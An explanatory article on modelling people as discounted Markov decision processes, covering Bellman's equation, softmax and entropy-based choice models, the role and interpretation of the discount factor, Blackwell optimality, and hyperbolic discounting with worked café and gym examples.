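# Discounted Markov Decision Processes as Models of Human Behaviour

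## What does it mean to model a person as a discounted Markov decision process?

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of someone who acts repeatedly in an environment that responds partly by chance. At each step the person is in some state and takes an action, which brings a numerical reward and leads, with certain probabilities, to a next state. In the discounted version the process never ends, and rewards count for less the later they come. Economists use the model to work out from people's choices what they want, and then to predict what they would do if a tax or a price changed. Computer scientists use it to infer a goal from demonstrations, so that a machine can help with the goal or pursue it alone. Some psychologists use it as a theory of how people infer one another's intentions.

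The mathematics came before any of these uses. Richard Bellman developed dynamic programming, the recursive method for solving such problems, in the 1950s, and Ronald Howard added a faster algorithm in his 1960 book *Dynamic Programming and Markov Processes*. Both men started from a known reward and looked for good decisions. Economists and artificial intelligence researchers later worked on inferring the reward from the decisions. In economics, Rust (1987), in *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, fitted the model to one man, Harold Zurcher, who decided when to replace engines as superintendent of maintenance at the bus company of Madison, Wisconsin. Rust chose this case because it was simple enough to show the method. He was extending Daniel McFadden's work of the 1970s on one-off choices, and economists call the resulting family of models dynamic discrete choice. In artificial intelligence,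 Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell posed much the same problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), which was how to extract the reward from optimal behaviour. They wanted to teach machines skills by demonstration and to find out what natural systems are optimising. The two literatures developed separate vocabularies, and Rust later surveyed them side by side with Rawat in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026).

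### The five parts and what they claim

A discounted MDP (S, A, P, R, γ) consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, transition probabilities P(s'|s,a), a reward R(s,a), and a discount factor γ, where 0 ≤ γ < 1. The states, actions and transition probabilities make up the environment, while the reward and discount factor belong to the person.

Suppose a person can be in one of two places, home (H) or a café (C). At home, staying gives a reward of 1 and going to the café gives 0. At the café, staying gives 2 and returning home gives 0. A person who sets out always arrives by the next step. The discount factor γ is 0.9. An observer who writes this down has made five claims about the person, any of which can be false.

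The states are the situations that the person can tell apart, or at least those that make a difference to them. If H and C are the only states, the thirtieth evening at home is the same to this person as the first. The model is called "Markov" because what happens next depends only on the present state and action. The observer can always loosen this restriction by putting more into the state. If boredom matters, "at home and bored" and "at home and fresh" become separate states. But each added quantity multiplies the number of states, so six such quantities, each measured on a ten-point scale, already give a million. Bellman called this growth the curse of dimensionality.

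The actions are what the person can do, and an observer who gets them wrong can easily mistake the error for a fact about the person's preferences. Suppose the café shuts for a month and the observer doesn't know. The person stays in every night, and the observer, thinking they could have gone, concludes that they have lost interest in coffee. Rachel Freedman and colleagues showed in 2020 that this kind of mistake is catastrophic for the inference in some cases, as Skalse and Abate (2024) report in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

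Transition probabilities describe what actually follows from each action, and the person also uses them to plan, so the observer is assuming that the person's beliefs are correct. Economists call this assumption rational expectations, and Rawat and Rust consider it a strong one. It is harmless in the café example, but it could badly distort a model of a maintenance manager who is wrong about how soon engines fail.

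The reward is what the person wants, expressed as a number for each step. Some authors let the number depend on the next state as well, and write R(s,a,s'). For any one set of transition probabilities this adds nothing, since, as Skalse and Abate point out, the observer can replace R(s,a,s') with its average over next states without changing any of the values. If a walk to the café has a reward of 4 when there is a free table and 0 when there isn't, and tables are free half the time, the person plans exactly as if the reward were always 2. But the average depends on those odds, so if the café gets busier, an observer who kept only the 2 will predict the wrong behaviour.

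The last component is γ, which sets how much later rewards count relative to sooner ones. A reward t steps ahead counts γ^t as much as the same reward now, so at γ = 0.9 a payoff of 2 at the next step is worth 1.8 today, and a payoff of 2 ten steps ahead is worth about 0.70. Keeping γ below 1 makes an endless stream of rewards add up to a finite number. The observer claims that this single number governs every trade-off between sooner and later, for every kind of reward and at every delay.

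### Values and the Bellman equation

A policy, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state. "Never move" is a policy, and so is "toss a coin every evening". The value of a policy in a state, V^π(s), is the expected total discounted reward for someone who starts in that state and follows the policy. A person who stays at home for good collects 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. A person who leaves at once and then stays at the café gets nothing for the first step and 2 for every step after it. The value of this policy is 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20 at the café and 0.9 × 20 = 18 at home, one step earlier.

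V(s) without a superscript stands for the best value that any policy achieves from s, and Q(s,a) for the value of taking action a first and choosing as well as possible from then on. Bellman's equation ties them together. In words, an action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever it leads, and a state is worth as much as the best action in it. In symbols:

Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ Σ P(s'|s,a) V(s')

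V(s) = max Q(s,a)

The sum runs over next states s' and the maximum over actions a. V and Q are defined in terms of each other, but we can find V by starting from any guess, putting it into the right-hand side, and using the result as the next guess. Each round cuts the largest error to at most γ times what it was, so the guesses converge to the only solution.

In the example, the guesses start at zero everywhere. After one round, V(H) is 1 and V(C) is 2. In the second round, staying at home is worth 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9 and going is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so staying is still better. That round also raises V(C) to 2 + 0.9 × 2 = 3.8. In the third round, staying is worth 1 + 0.9 × 1.9 = 2.71 and going is worth 0.9 × 3.8 = 3.42, so going is better, as it is in every later round. Because the guesses started from zero, the values after k rounds are also the correct values for a person with exactly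 k steps left. The trip is therefore worth making with three steps left but not with two.

The guesses settle at V(C) = 20 and V(H) = 18. The action values are Q(H,go) = 18, Q(H,stay) = 17.2, Q(C,stay) = 20 and Q(C,return) = 16.2. Q(H,stay) is higher than 10, the value of a life at home, because it is the value of staying for one step and then doing the best thing, which is to leave. By staying, the person gains 1 now but delays a prospect worth 18 by one step, which reduces its value by a tenth, or 1.8. Waiting one evening is therefore worth 0.8 less than going now.

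### From reward to behaviour

To predict what the person will do, the observer also needs a rule for how values lead to choices. Skalse and Abate find that most work on inferring rewards assumes one of three such rules.

The simplest assumption is that the person is optimal and always takes an action with the highest Q. In our example, the person leaves home at the first opportunity and never comes back. An evening at home then has probability zero, so observing even one refutes the whole model. In real data, people often act differently in states that look the same to an observer, and so does the same person on different days. Rawat and Rust call this the problem of statistical degeneracy, and it is the practical reason nearly everyone who fits these models to people adds some randomness.

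A Boltzmann-rational person takes each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/σ):

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/σ) / Σ exp(Q(s,a')/σ)

with the sum running over all the actions a' open in s. Machine-learning researchers call the formula softmax, and economists call it the multinomial logit. The temperature σ sets how much a difference in value matters. At σ = 1 the gap of 0.8 at home makes going e^0.8, or about 2.2, times as likely as staying, so the person goes with probability 0.69. At the café the gap is 3.8, and the person stays with probability 0.98. Expensive mistakes are rarer than cheap ones, which seems right as a first description of people. Lower σ to 0.1 and the person leaves home with probability 0.9997. Raise it to 10 and the decision is close to a coin toss, at 0.52.

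The Q in the formula is the value of taking an action and then choosing perfectly ever after. Oddly, then, the person wavers tonight but plans as though all their later choices will be perfect.

Soft-optimal behaviour removes the oddity. Here the person maximises the expected discounted sum of reward plus σ times the entropy of the policy at each step. Entropy measures how spread out the choice probabilities are: −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s), which is 0 when the choice is certain and log 2, about 0.69, for an even choice between two actions. The solution has the same softmax form, with different values inside it:

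Q^soft(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ Σ P(s'|s,a) V^soft(s')

V^soft(s) = σ log Σ exp(Q^soft(s,a)/σ)

This equation differs from Bellman's only in replacing the maximum with a smooth function. That function exceeds the maximum by at most σ times the log of the number of actions, and the equation still has a unique solution by the same argument as before. For our person at σ = 1, the solution is V^soft(C) = 20.34 and V^soft(H) = 18.84. The gap between going and staying shrinks from 0.8 to 0.35.

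| Link from reward to behaviour | Leaves home | Stays at the café |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Optimal | 1 | 1 |
| Boltzmann-rational, σ = 1 | 0.69 | 0.98 |
| Soft-optimal, σ = 1 | 0.59 | 0.97 |

Home gains in the soft calculation because the choice there is close, and close choices have high entropy. The entropy bonus is about 0.68 for each step at home and 0.15 for each step at the café. An observer who infers rewards from behaviour can therefore get them wrong by assuming the wrong model. Suppose the person is soft-optimal but the observer assumes they are Boltzmann-rational. If the observer knows that the café's reward is 2 and sees the person leave home on 59% of occasions, the observer will infer a reward of 1.45 for staying at home, when the true reward is 1.

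Terminology in this literature is inconsistent. Some authors use "Boltzmann rationality" for a model in which whole sequences of actions have probabilities proportional to the exponential of their discounted reward. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) does this and identifies the model with the maximum-entropy policy, which puts it closer to soft-optimality. The letter β is even more confusing, because economists use it for the discount factor, while Skalse and Abate use it for the inverse of the temperature.

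### Two readings of softmax

Taken literally, the entropy bonus in soft-optimal behaviour means that a person likes randomness in their own choices and will give up some reward for it. Rawat and Rust don't see why people should care about the entropy of their own policy, which seems right if the claim is about what people enjoy. Skalse and Abate suggest that the bonus roughly captures the caution of people who know that they sometimes slip up. Such a person may sensibly take a direct train instead of a route with several changes that is slightly faster if every connection works. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a more pragmatic reason for the bonus. It lets an algorithm treat a demonstrator's suboptimal actions as random mistakes, so that an imperfect demonstration does not have probability zero.

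Economists have another explanation for why choices look random, which goes back to McFadden and to Rust's model of Zurcher. The person knows things the observer doesn't, such as that it is raining tonight or that a friend has just texted from the café. The model represents these by adding a shock ε(a) to the reward of each action a, which the person sees before choosing and the observer never sees. The person takes the action with the largest Q^soft(s,a) + ε(a), without randomising. Each choice is the best one given everything they know, and it looks random only because the observer can't see the shocks.

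To turn this into a formula, the observer has to assume a distribution for the shocks. Usually they are assumed to be independent across actions and steps and to follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the right, with mean zero and scale σ. The choice probabilities are then exactly softmax. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) gives a short proof for σ = 1. A Gumbel variable with location ν falls below x with probability exp(−e^(−(x−ν))). The probability that several independent ones all fall below x is the product of those probabilities, exp(−e^(−x) Σ e^ν), which is the formula for a single Gumbel variable with location log Σ e^ν. So the best of the shocked options has, on average, the value log Σ exp(Q^soft), which is the soft value of the state. A similar calculation shows that the probability that a particular option is best is its exp(Q^soft)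 divided by the sum of exp(Q^soft) over all options.

In the entropy story, the action probabilities q(a) maximise Σ q(a) Q^soft(s,a) plus the entropy of q. Setting the derivative to zero makes Q^soft(s,a) − log q(a) the same for every action, so q(a) is proportional to exp(Q^soft(s,a)), and substituting this back gives a maximum of log Σ exp(Q^soft) again. Both stories therefore lead to the same equation, with the same unique solution and the same policy. Kang concludes that no amount of data on states, actions and next states can distinguish them. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) likewise treats the two formulations as one structural model.

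The correspondence extends beyond the choice probabilities. On evenings when our soft-optimal person goes out, the shock in favour of going averages −log 0.59, about 0.53. On evenings when they stay in, the shock in favour of staying averages −log 0.41, about 0.88, because it takes a better reason to keep them at home. The average over all evenings is 0.68, which equals the entropy bonus at home. Economists interpret this quantity as good reasons that nobody recorded, while computer scientists interpret it as a liking for unpredictability.

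Which account is right doesn't affect predictions of what the person does in this environment, but it matters to anyone who wants to help them. Nudging the person out of the door does them a favour if they stayed in by mistake, and a disservice if they stayed in because of a headache. Some papers blur this distinction even when they use the shock account. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Choice Probabilities* (2017), for example, explains the shock as allowing for "non-optimal behavior" that arises from an unobserved factor of the environment or of the agent. Choices alone won't show which account is right, but a wider set of observations might. If an observer starts to record the weather and finds that the evenings at home become much easier to predict, they have some reason to prefer the economists' account.

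The shock assumptions are convenient, which is a reason to be a little suspicious of them. Rawat and Rust acknowledge that the Gumbel distribution is used because it gives closed-form answers, which normally distributed shocks would not, and that shocks are assumed to be independent from one step to the next to keep the computation manageable. Independence is plausible for a headache, which may be gone by tomorrow, but not for flu or a habit, which lasts longer.

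Laidlaw and Dragan think such models differ most clearly from people in that, given the present state, the predicted action does not depend on anything the person did before. Suppose an observer knows the reward, models a person as Boltzmann-rational with σ = 1, and watches them stay at home ten evenings in a row. The model gave that run a chance of about one in 120,000, yet it still puts the probability of going out on the eleventh evening at 0.69. People who err tend to err the same way each time, so a neighbour would expect the person to stay at home again. The observer can correct the prediction by making a new claim about the person, either that they like home better than first thought, which changes the reward, or that something is keeping them in, which adds a state to the model.

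### Where the reward comes from

The calculations so far assume a reward of 1 for a step at home and 2 for a step at the café, without justifying either number. Laidlaw and Dragan, who model a person in the same infinite-horizon setting, allow the observer either to learn the reward or to specify it in advance. To learn it, the observer watches what people do in another environment and infers a reward that would explain their behaviour. Rawat and Rust specify it in advance for chess, with 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

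## What does the discount factor do, and why must it be below one?

In the café example, where an evening is worth 1 at home, 2 at the café and nothing on the way, the person's choice depends on γ as well as the rewards. Staying home forever is worth 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), while leaving now is worth 2γ/(1 − γ). Leaving is better when 2γ is more than 1, so the person leaves if γ is above 0.5 and stays home forever if it is below. At γ = 0.4, for instance, staying is worth 1.67 and leaving 1.33.

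At γ = 0 the person is fully short-sighted, so staying is worth 1 and going is worth 0, even if an evening at the café were worth a million. At higher values of γ, a longer trip can also make the person stay. If the trip took five evenings instead of one, only a person with γ above 0.87 would make it, and for ten evenings the threshold would be 0.93.

### What goes wrong at one

If no reward is larger than M in absolute value, then no policy can be worth more than M + γM + γ²M + … = M/(1 − γ). In the example M is 2, so at γ = 0.9 the limit is 20, which is the value of staying at the café forever.

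At γ = 1 this limit disappears. Staying at home gives 1 + 1 + 1 + … and going gives 0 + 2 + 2 + …, and both sums are infinite. So is the total for someone who puts off leaving for a thousand evenings. The totals therefore can't rank these policies, even though going at once looks clearly best. Bellman's equation has no finite solution either, because V(C) would have to be at least 2 + V(C). The problem comes from combining γ = 1 with a process that never ends. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) points out that discounting is optional in a task with a fixed end.

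### The contraction argument

Write T for the right-hand side of Bellman's equation, so that (TV)(s) is the largest value of R(s,a) + γ Σ P(s'|s,a) V(s') over the actions a, and a solution is a V that T leaves unchanged. T is a contraction, which means that it brings any two guesses closer together. If ‖V − W‖ is the maximum norm, the largest difference between V and W in any single state, then

‖TV − TW‖ ≤ γ ‖V − W‖

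To prove this, let d be ‖V − W‖. In every state V is at most W + d, so the average of V over next states is at most d above the average of W, whatever the probabilities of those states. Multiplying by γ and adding R(s,a) shows that each action's value is at most γd higher under V than under W. The same bound holds for the maximum over actions, so (TV)(s) ≤ (TW)(s) + γd. Swapping V and W gives the inequality in the other direction.

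The inequality can fail for the Euclidean norm (the square root of the summed squares), which is the norm Rawat and Rust use to state it. At γ = 0.9, the true values are 18 at home and 20 at the café. If a guess is correct at home and 1 too high at the café, one round of T makes it 0.9 too high in both places, because the person at home is heading for the café. The largest error falls from 1 to 0.9, but the Euclidean distance from the true values rises from 1 to 1.27.

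Bellman's equation has at most one solution. If V and W both solved it, T would leave both unchanged, so the distance between them would be at most γ times itself. Since γ is below one, that distance must be zero. A solution also exists, because when we apply T repeatedly, each change is at most γ times the previous one, so the guesses converge to one. This is why the repeated guessing in the previous section, called value iteration, works. After k rounds, its error is at most γ^k times the error of the first guess.

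A policy is optimal if, in each state, it always takes the same action and that action attains the maximum in Bellman's equation for V. The policy's value satisfies the equation with that action in place of the maximum. V satisfies this new equation too, and the equation has only one solution by the same argument, so the policy's value is V.

The person cannot do better by tossing coins, remembering the past or changing the rule over time. Let d be the most by which any policy beats V in any state, which is finite because all values are bounded. After the first step of such a policy, the rest is also a policy, so from there it beats V by at most d. Its total value is then at most an average of Q(s,a) + γd over the actions it might take first, which is no more than V(s) + γd. So d ≤ γd, and because γ is below one, d cannot be positive. An observer who assumes that the person is optimal can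 therefore consider only deterministic policies that never change. This would be wrong with a deadline, where the best action can depend on how many steps are left. Gleave and Toyer attribute the difference to the symmetry of an infinite-horizon process over time.

All of these guarantees weaken as γ nears 1. To cut its error to a thousandth, value iteration may need 66 rounds at γ = 0.9 and 6,905 at γ = 0.999, and the work in each round grows with the number of actions times the square of the number of states. Howard's algorithm, policy iteration, needs only a few rounds in practice, but each round requires solving a system of linear equations, and that work grows with the cube of the number of states.

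Approximate answers also become harder to check as γ approaches one. Rawat and Rust explain that the error in a guess at the value function can be up to 1/(1 − γ) times the gap it leaves between the two sides of Bellman's equation. At γ = 0.99, a guess that is 50 too high in every state leaves a gap of only 0.5. This error doesn't affect predicted choices, because it raises every action's value equally, but an error that differs between states may change them.

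A discount factor close to one is a bigger problem for algorithms that aren't given the transition probabilities and must learn from experience. *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) cites such methods whose complexity scales with 1/(1 − γ)³, so raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies it by a thousand.

### How far ahead a discounting person looks

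The quantity 1/(1 − γ) is called the effective horizon because it is roughly the number of steps ahead that matter to the person. It equals the sum of the weights 1 + γ + γ² + …, so for a person with γ = 0.9 the weights add up to ten, the same total as for someone who counts ten steps in full and ignores everything later.

| γ | Effective horizon (steps) | Delay that halves a reward's weight | Steps that carry 90% of the weight | Rounds to cut the error to a thousandth |
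| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 6.6 | 22 | 66 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 69 | 230 | 688 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 693 | 2,302 | 6,905 |

Rewards beyond the horizon still count, though. At γ = 0.9, about a third of the weight lies beyond the first ten steps, and a large enough reward matters from much further away. A reward of 100 thirty steps ahead is worth 4.2 now, more than two evenings at the café.

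Raising γ can switch a person's choice from a quick reward to a slower one and then back again. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) gives an example whose numbers we can present as a choice between a quiet evening and a party. The evening is worth 1 now and nothing afterwards. The party brings 0 now, 6 at the next step and −8 at the step after that, when the hangover arrives, so it is worth 6γ − 8γ². A person with γ below 0.25 stays in because the party is too far off to matter. Between 0.25 and 0.5 the person goes. Above 0.5 the person stays in again because the hangover now matters too.

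*Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a similar example with rewards of 0, 50 and −50. Grand-Clément and Petrik prove that, given enough states and suitable rewards, the ranking of two policies can reverse at every discount factor in any finite list. So an observer who sees someone decline the party can't tell from this alone whether they are very short-sighted or fairly far-sighted.

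### Discounting as a chance of ending

We can get the same values without discounting if the process continues after each step with probability γ and otherwise ends. The person receives the reward t steps ahead only if the process continues t times in a row, which has probability γ^t. The expected undiscounted total is therefore the sum over t of γ^t times the expected reward t steps ahead, which is the discounted value.

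The idea is at least as old as Lloyd Shapley's 1953 paper on stochastic games, in which two players move through a set of states together. Shapley assumed that play stops at each step with at least some probability s. Kalogiannis (2021), in *Shapley's Stochastic Games*, goes through the proof, in which total winnings are at most M/s and the operator corresponding to T is a contraction with factor 1 − s. These are the results above with 1 − s in place of γ.

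Ribera Borrell, Richter and Schütte (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Random Time Horizons*, stress that discounting and random termination are equivalent only in expectation. At γ = 0.9, a person who stays at home for good and gets a reward of 1 each evening has a discounted total of exactly 10. If the process instead has a one in ten chance of ending after each evening, their undiscounted total is 10 on average, with a standard deviation of about 9.5, and one time in ten they get only the first evening's reward. This difference might matter a lot to someone who dislikes risk, but not to someone who maximises expected reward.

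The chance of ending also has to be the same everywhere. Shapley let it depend on the state and the players' moves, which a single γ can't represent. If the walk to the café is dangerous, the observer has to model the danger separately, by adding a state for "the process is over" and a probability of entering it.

### Three readings of γ, and a test

γ could measure impatience or the chance that everything stops. The modeller may also have included it just to make the mathematics work, in which case it measures nothing about the person. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), economists treat γ as a fact about preferences. The justification goes back to Koopmans, who showed in 1960 that a single constant factor follows if people prefer the earlier of two equal rewards and care only about relative delays, not calendar dates. Real people may not fit these axioms.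 Reinforcement learning researchers, who study algorithms that learn by trial and error, more often treat γ as a setting for the user to choose.

These readings have different implications when the environment changes. Suppose a person's γ is 0.9 because there is a 10% chance each evening that their employer will transfer them to another city. If the employer then rules out a transfer, γ should rise towards 1, whereas it should stay at 0.9 if it reflected impatience. On the survival reading, then, γ is part of the environment, and an observer who treats it as a trait of the person will use the wrong value when the environment changes. Both explanations can be partly true, in which case γ is the product of an impatience factor and a survival probability. If γ was only a mathematical convenience, there is no reason to expect it to predict anything.

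Converting γ to clock time is a quick way to test whether it plausibly measures impatience. A factor of γ per step becomes γ^n over n steps. Someone who discounts by a factor of 0.95 a year, which corresponds to an interest rate of about 5.3%, discounts by a factor of about 1 − 1.6 × 10⁻⁹ per second. In a model with one-second steps and γ = 0.99, a reward loses half its weight in 69 seconds, and a reward an hour away counts about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ as much as one now. People who wait an hour for food to cook are not that impatient. If γ is instead the probability of continuing after each step, 0.99 means that the process lasts 100 seconds on average, which could be right for a round of a video game but not for most of what people do, so modellers usually choose such a value for convenience.

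The café example also fails this test. If each step is one evening, a γ of 0.9 means that an evening at the café a month from now counts about 4% as much as one tonight, and one a year away counts about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ as much. A yearly factor of 0.95 corresponds to about 0.99986 per evening, which gives an effective horizon of about 7,000 evenings.

Modellers can also change a goal by accident when they change the step length. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* warns that the discount factor is part of the objective and should not be confused with the sampling interval. An engineer who shortens the step from one second to a tenth of a second and leaves γ at 0.99 cuts the half-life of a reward from 69 seconds to 6.9. To keep the old goal, the engineer would need a γ of about 0.999 and a tenth of the reward at each step.

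Choosing γ for convenience can be reasonable. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) notes that discounting generally reduces the error and variance that come from distant rewards, so a modeller may deliberately prefer a short horizon. But it would be a mistake to report a γ chosen this way as a finding about the person being modelled.

### Doing without γ

If neither impatience nor an ending justifies a particular γ, the observer might want to replace it with the average reward per step over the long run. This average is 1 for someone who stays at home and 2 for someone who leaves, so it ranks them as we wanted. But it ignores anything that happens in a finite time. Someone who waits a thousand evenings before leaving also averages 2, and so counts as doing as well as possible.

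Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019), in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*, nevertheless argue for maximising the average reward in tasks that never end. A learner that can choose any policy always has one that is best in every state. Their main objection to discounting is that there may be no such policy when the learner can't represent every policy, as is usual when there are too many states to list.

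Suppose the person in the café example can follow only one rule for both places, moving with the same probability every evening. At γ = 0.9, never moving is worth 10 from home and 20 from the café, while moving one evening in ten is worth 11.9 from home and 15.1 from the café. The better rule depends on where the person starts, and the discounted model does not determine how much each starting point should count.

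Naik and colleagues suggest weighting each state's value by the share of time the policy spends in that state, and they show that γ then has no effect on how policies rank. A person who moves between two places one evening in ten spends half their time in each, so with γ = 0.9 the weighted value is 13.5. Multiplying this by 1 − γ gives the average reward, 1.35, and any other γ would give the same result.

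This seems right, but the average reward also has a problem in the same example. As the probability of moving shrinks towards zero, the average rises towards 1.5, but at exactly zero it jumps to 1 or 2, depending on where the person starts. Naik and colleagues exclude such cases with conditions they call mild. Grand-Clément and Petrik count these jumps among the difficulties of working with averages, and add that the corresponding Bellman operator is not a contraction. The complaint about discounting does not apply if an observer assumes that the person can follow any policy. It is more relevant if the observer models a person with limited memory or attention.

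Blackwell (1962), in *Discrete Dynamic Programming*, called the undiscounted problem "substantially more difficult" and treated it as the limit of the discounted problem as γ approaches 1. He proved that, if there are finitely many states and actions, a single policy is optimal for every γ close enough to 1. The value of a fixed policy solves a set of linear equations that involve γ, so it is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. The difference between two such values is therefore either zero for every γ or zero at only finitely many points. Since there are only finitely many deterministic policies to compare, their ranking stops changing once γ passes some point below 1. In the café example this point is 0.5, and the policy that is optimal beyond it, called Blackwell-optimal, is to leave at once. Waiting a thousand evenings has the same average but is not Blackwell-optimal.

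The result gives a way to put success before speed, which *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies to training reasoning models. With γ close enough to 1, the best policy is the quickest of those that succeed most often. A quicker policy that succeeds less often may be optimal if γ is lower.

Grand-Clément and Petrik define the Blackwell discount factor as the threshold above which every optimal policy is also Blackwell-optimal. This threshold can be higher than the discount factor from which a Blackwell-optimal policy stays optimal. Suppose there is a third option besides the quiet evening and the party, with rewards of 0 now, then 8/3, then −16/9. Its value peaks at 1 when γ = 0.75, the only point where it ties with the quiet evening. The quiet evening is optimal from 0.5 onwards, but someone who solves the problem at exactly 0.75 could choose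 the third option, which is not Blackwell-optimal. The threshold is therefore 0.75.

They also derive an upper limit for the threshold from the number of states, the size of the rewards and the fractions in the transition probabilities. This limit holds for every finite process but is extremely conservative. For the café, it is about 1 − 5 × 10⁻⁹, while the true threshold is 0.5.

Allamigeon and colleagues have since tightened such limits, but they also show that better bounds can help only so much, because the threshold in some small processes is extremely close to 1. In one example, the process has a chain of n states with transition probabilities of 1/M along it, and the distance from the threshold to 1 shrinks in proportion to 1/M^(n−1). With seven states and M = 10, that factor is one millionth. Naik and colleagues point out that, in practice, the threshold depends on transition probabilities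 that a learner usually doesn't know, and that moving γ towards 1 to be safe makes learning unstable.

Blackwell's result is mostly good news for an observer modelling an optimal person, because the exact value of γ doesn't matter once it is above the threshold. In the café example, any γ above 0.5 gives the same prediction. But if the person's choices are noisy, the exact value matters even above the threshold. There, the gap in value between going and staying is 2γ − 1, so a Boltzmann-rational person with σ = 1 leaves home with probability 0.55 at γ = 0.6 and 0.69 at γ = 0.9. The probability never rises above 0.73, however patient the person is.

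## Which preferences can a reward with a fixed discount factor not express?

A person with a constant γ never changes their mind about two dated rewards just because both are closer. Suppose the choice is between a reward of 10 on day 10 and a reward of 15 on day 12. On day 0 these are worth 10γ^10 and 15γ^12, and on day 10 they are worth 10 and 15γ². Dividing the day 0 values by γ^10 gives the day 10 values, so the ranking is the same on both days. The person prefers the larger reward if γ is above √(2/3), about 0.82, and the smaller one if γ is below it.

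Paul Samuelson proposed a constant discount factor to economists in 1937, before Koopmans derived one from axioms. A constant factor is the only way of weighting the future that rules out changes of mind. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) credits Robert Strotz with proving this in 1955, and states the result for any discount function d, where d(t) is the weight on a reward t steps ahead and d(0) = 1.

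Suppose a person weights a reward t steps away by d(t), with d(0) = 1, and chooses between x after n steps and y after n + 1 steps. They prefer x if x/y is greater than d(n + 1)/d(n). If that ratio differed between two delays, we could pick rewards with x/y between the two values, and the person's preference would flip as the rewards approached. A person whose preferences never flip this way must therefore have the same ratio at every delay, so d(t) = γ^t with γ = d(1).

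### Preference reversals

The best-known alternative to a fixed discount factor is hyperbolic discounting, which gives a reward t steps ahead the weight 1/(1 + kt), where a larger k means steeper discounting. With k = 1 and t in days, the first day of delay halves a reward's weight, while the eleventh reduces the remaining weight by only a twelfth. On day 0, a reward of 15 on day 12 is worth 15/13, or 1.15, and a reward of 10 on day 10 is worth 10/11, or 0.91, so the person intends to wait for the 15. On day 10, the 10 is worth its full value and the 15, still two days away, is worth only 5. The preference switches on day 7, when both are worth 2.5. No γ can reproduce this switch, because any γ that makes the 15 worth more on day 0 also makes it worth more on day 10.

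Skalse and Abate cite experiments from 1981 onwards as evidence that discounting in people and other animals is closer to hyperbolic than exponential, and they note that people in experiments reverse their preferences as hyperbolic discounting predicts. Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue reviewed the research on people in 2002 and concluded that the standard discounted model "has little empirical support", as quoted by Pitis (2019) in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*. Pitis doesn't think this invalidates discounting as a standard for rational choice, since people often fall short of such standards. That may be right, but it doesn't help an observer who wants to describe how a particular person chooses.

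Noise could also cause a reversal in the data. For example, a Boltzmann-rational person with γ = 0.8 and σ = 1 might slightly prefer the ten on both days. On day 10 the gap in value is 0.4, and they choose the ten with probability 0.60. On day 0 the gap is only 0.04, so they choose the two options almost equally often. If an experimenter asks on both days, this person switches from fifteen to ten 29% of the time and from ten to fifteen 20% of the time. Because the first switch is more common, the data look like hyperbolic discounting, although γ is constant. But noise alone can't make the person choose the fifteen more often than not on day 0 and the ten more often than not on day 10.

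Uncertainty about risk is another possible cause. Suppose a person isn't impatient but thinks that something may cancel both offers, at a constant daily rate they don't know. If their beliefs about the rate follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, the chance that the offers survive t days is the average of e^(−λt) over those beliefs, which is 1/(1 + t). On day 0 this person answers every question like the hyperbolic discounter, taking ten now over fifteen in two days but fifteen on day 12 over ten on day 10. If the offers still stand on day 10, the person has learned that the risk is probably low. The chance of surviving two more days is then 11/13, so the fifteen is worth 12.7 and they still prefer it to the ten. Because the two people give the same answers on day 0, an experimenter can tell them apart only by asking again later, for example on day 10.

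### Planning when preferences will change

A person whose preferences reverse can respond in several ways, which Skalse and Abate explain with the example of someone deciding whether to join a gym. Joining costs 1, exercising at the next step costs 16, and the benefits one step later are worth 30. Going home is always worth 0. If a reward t steps away is weighted by 1/(1 + t), joining and then exercising is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1 at the start, so it is better than going home. Once the person has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so going home is better.

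A resolute person joins and exercises, because they stick to the ranking they had at the start. A naive person makes the plan that looks best now, without foreseeing that they will abandon it, so they join and then go home. A sophisticated person foresees this and never joins. With a constant γ, all three ways of planning are the same. The sophisticated person would gain from a contract that removed the option of leaving the gym, since the plan would then be worth 1 instead of 0. Someone with a constant γ, correct beliefs and optimal choices never gains from losing an option, so an observer who sees a person pay to remove one of their own options has a reason to doubt the standard model.

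Hyperbolic discounting can also give infinite values in processes that never end. The weights 1, 1/2, 1/3, … add up to infinity, so staying at home every evening for a reward of 1 has no finite value. Skalse and Abate therefore assume that the process is certain to end within a fixed number of steps. Under this assumption, resolute, naive and sophisticated policies all exist, and the naive and sophisticated ones can be chosen to depend only on the current state. A resolute person may also have to keep track of the time, because the right action can depend on how long ago they made the plan.

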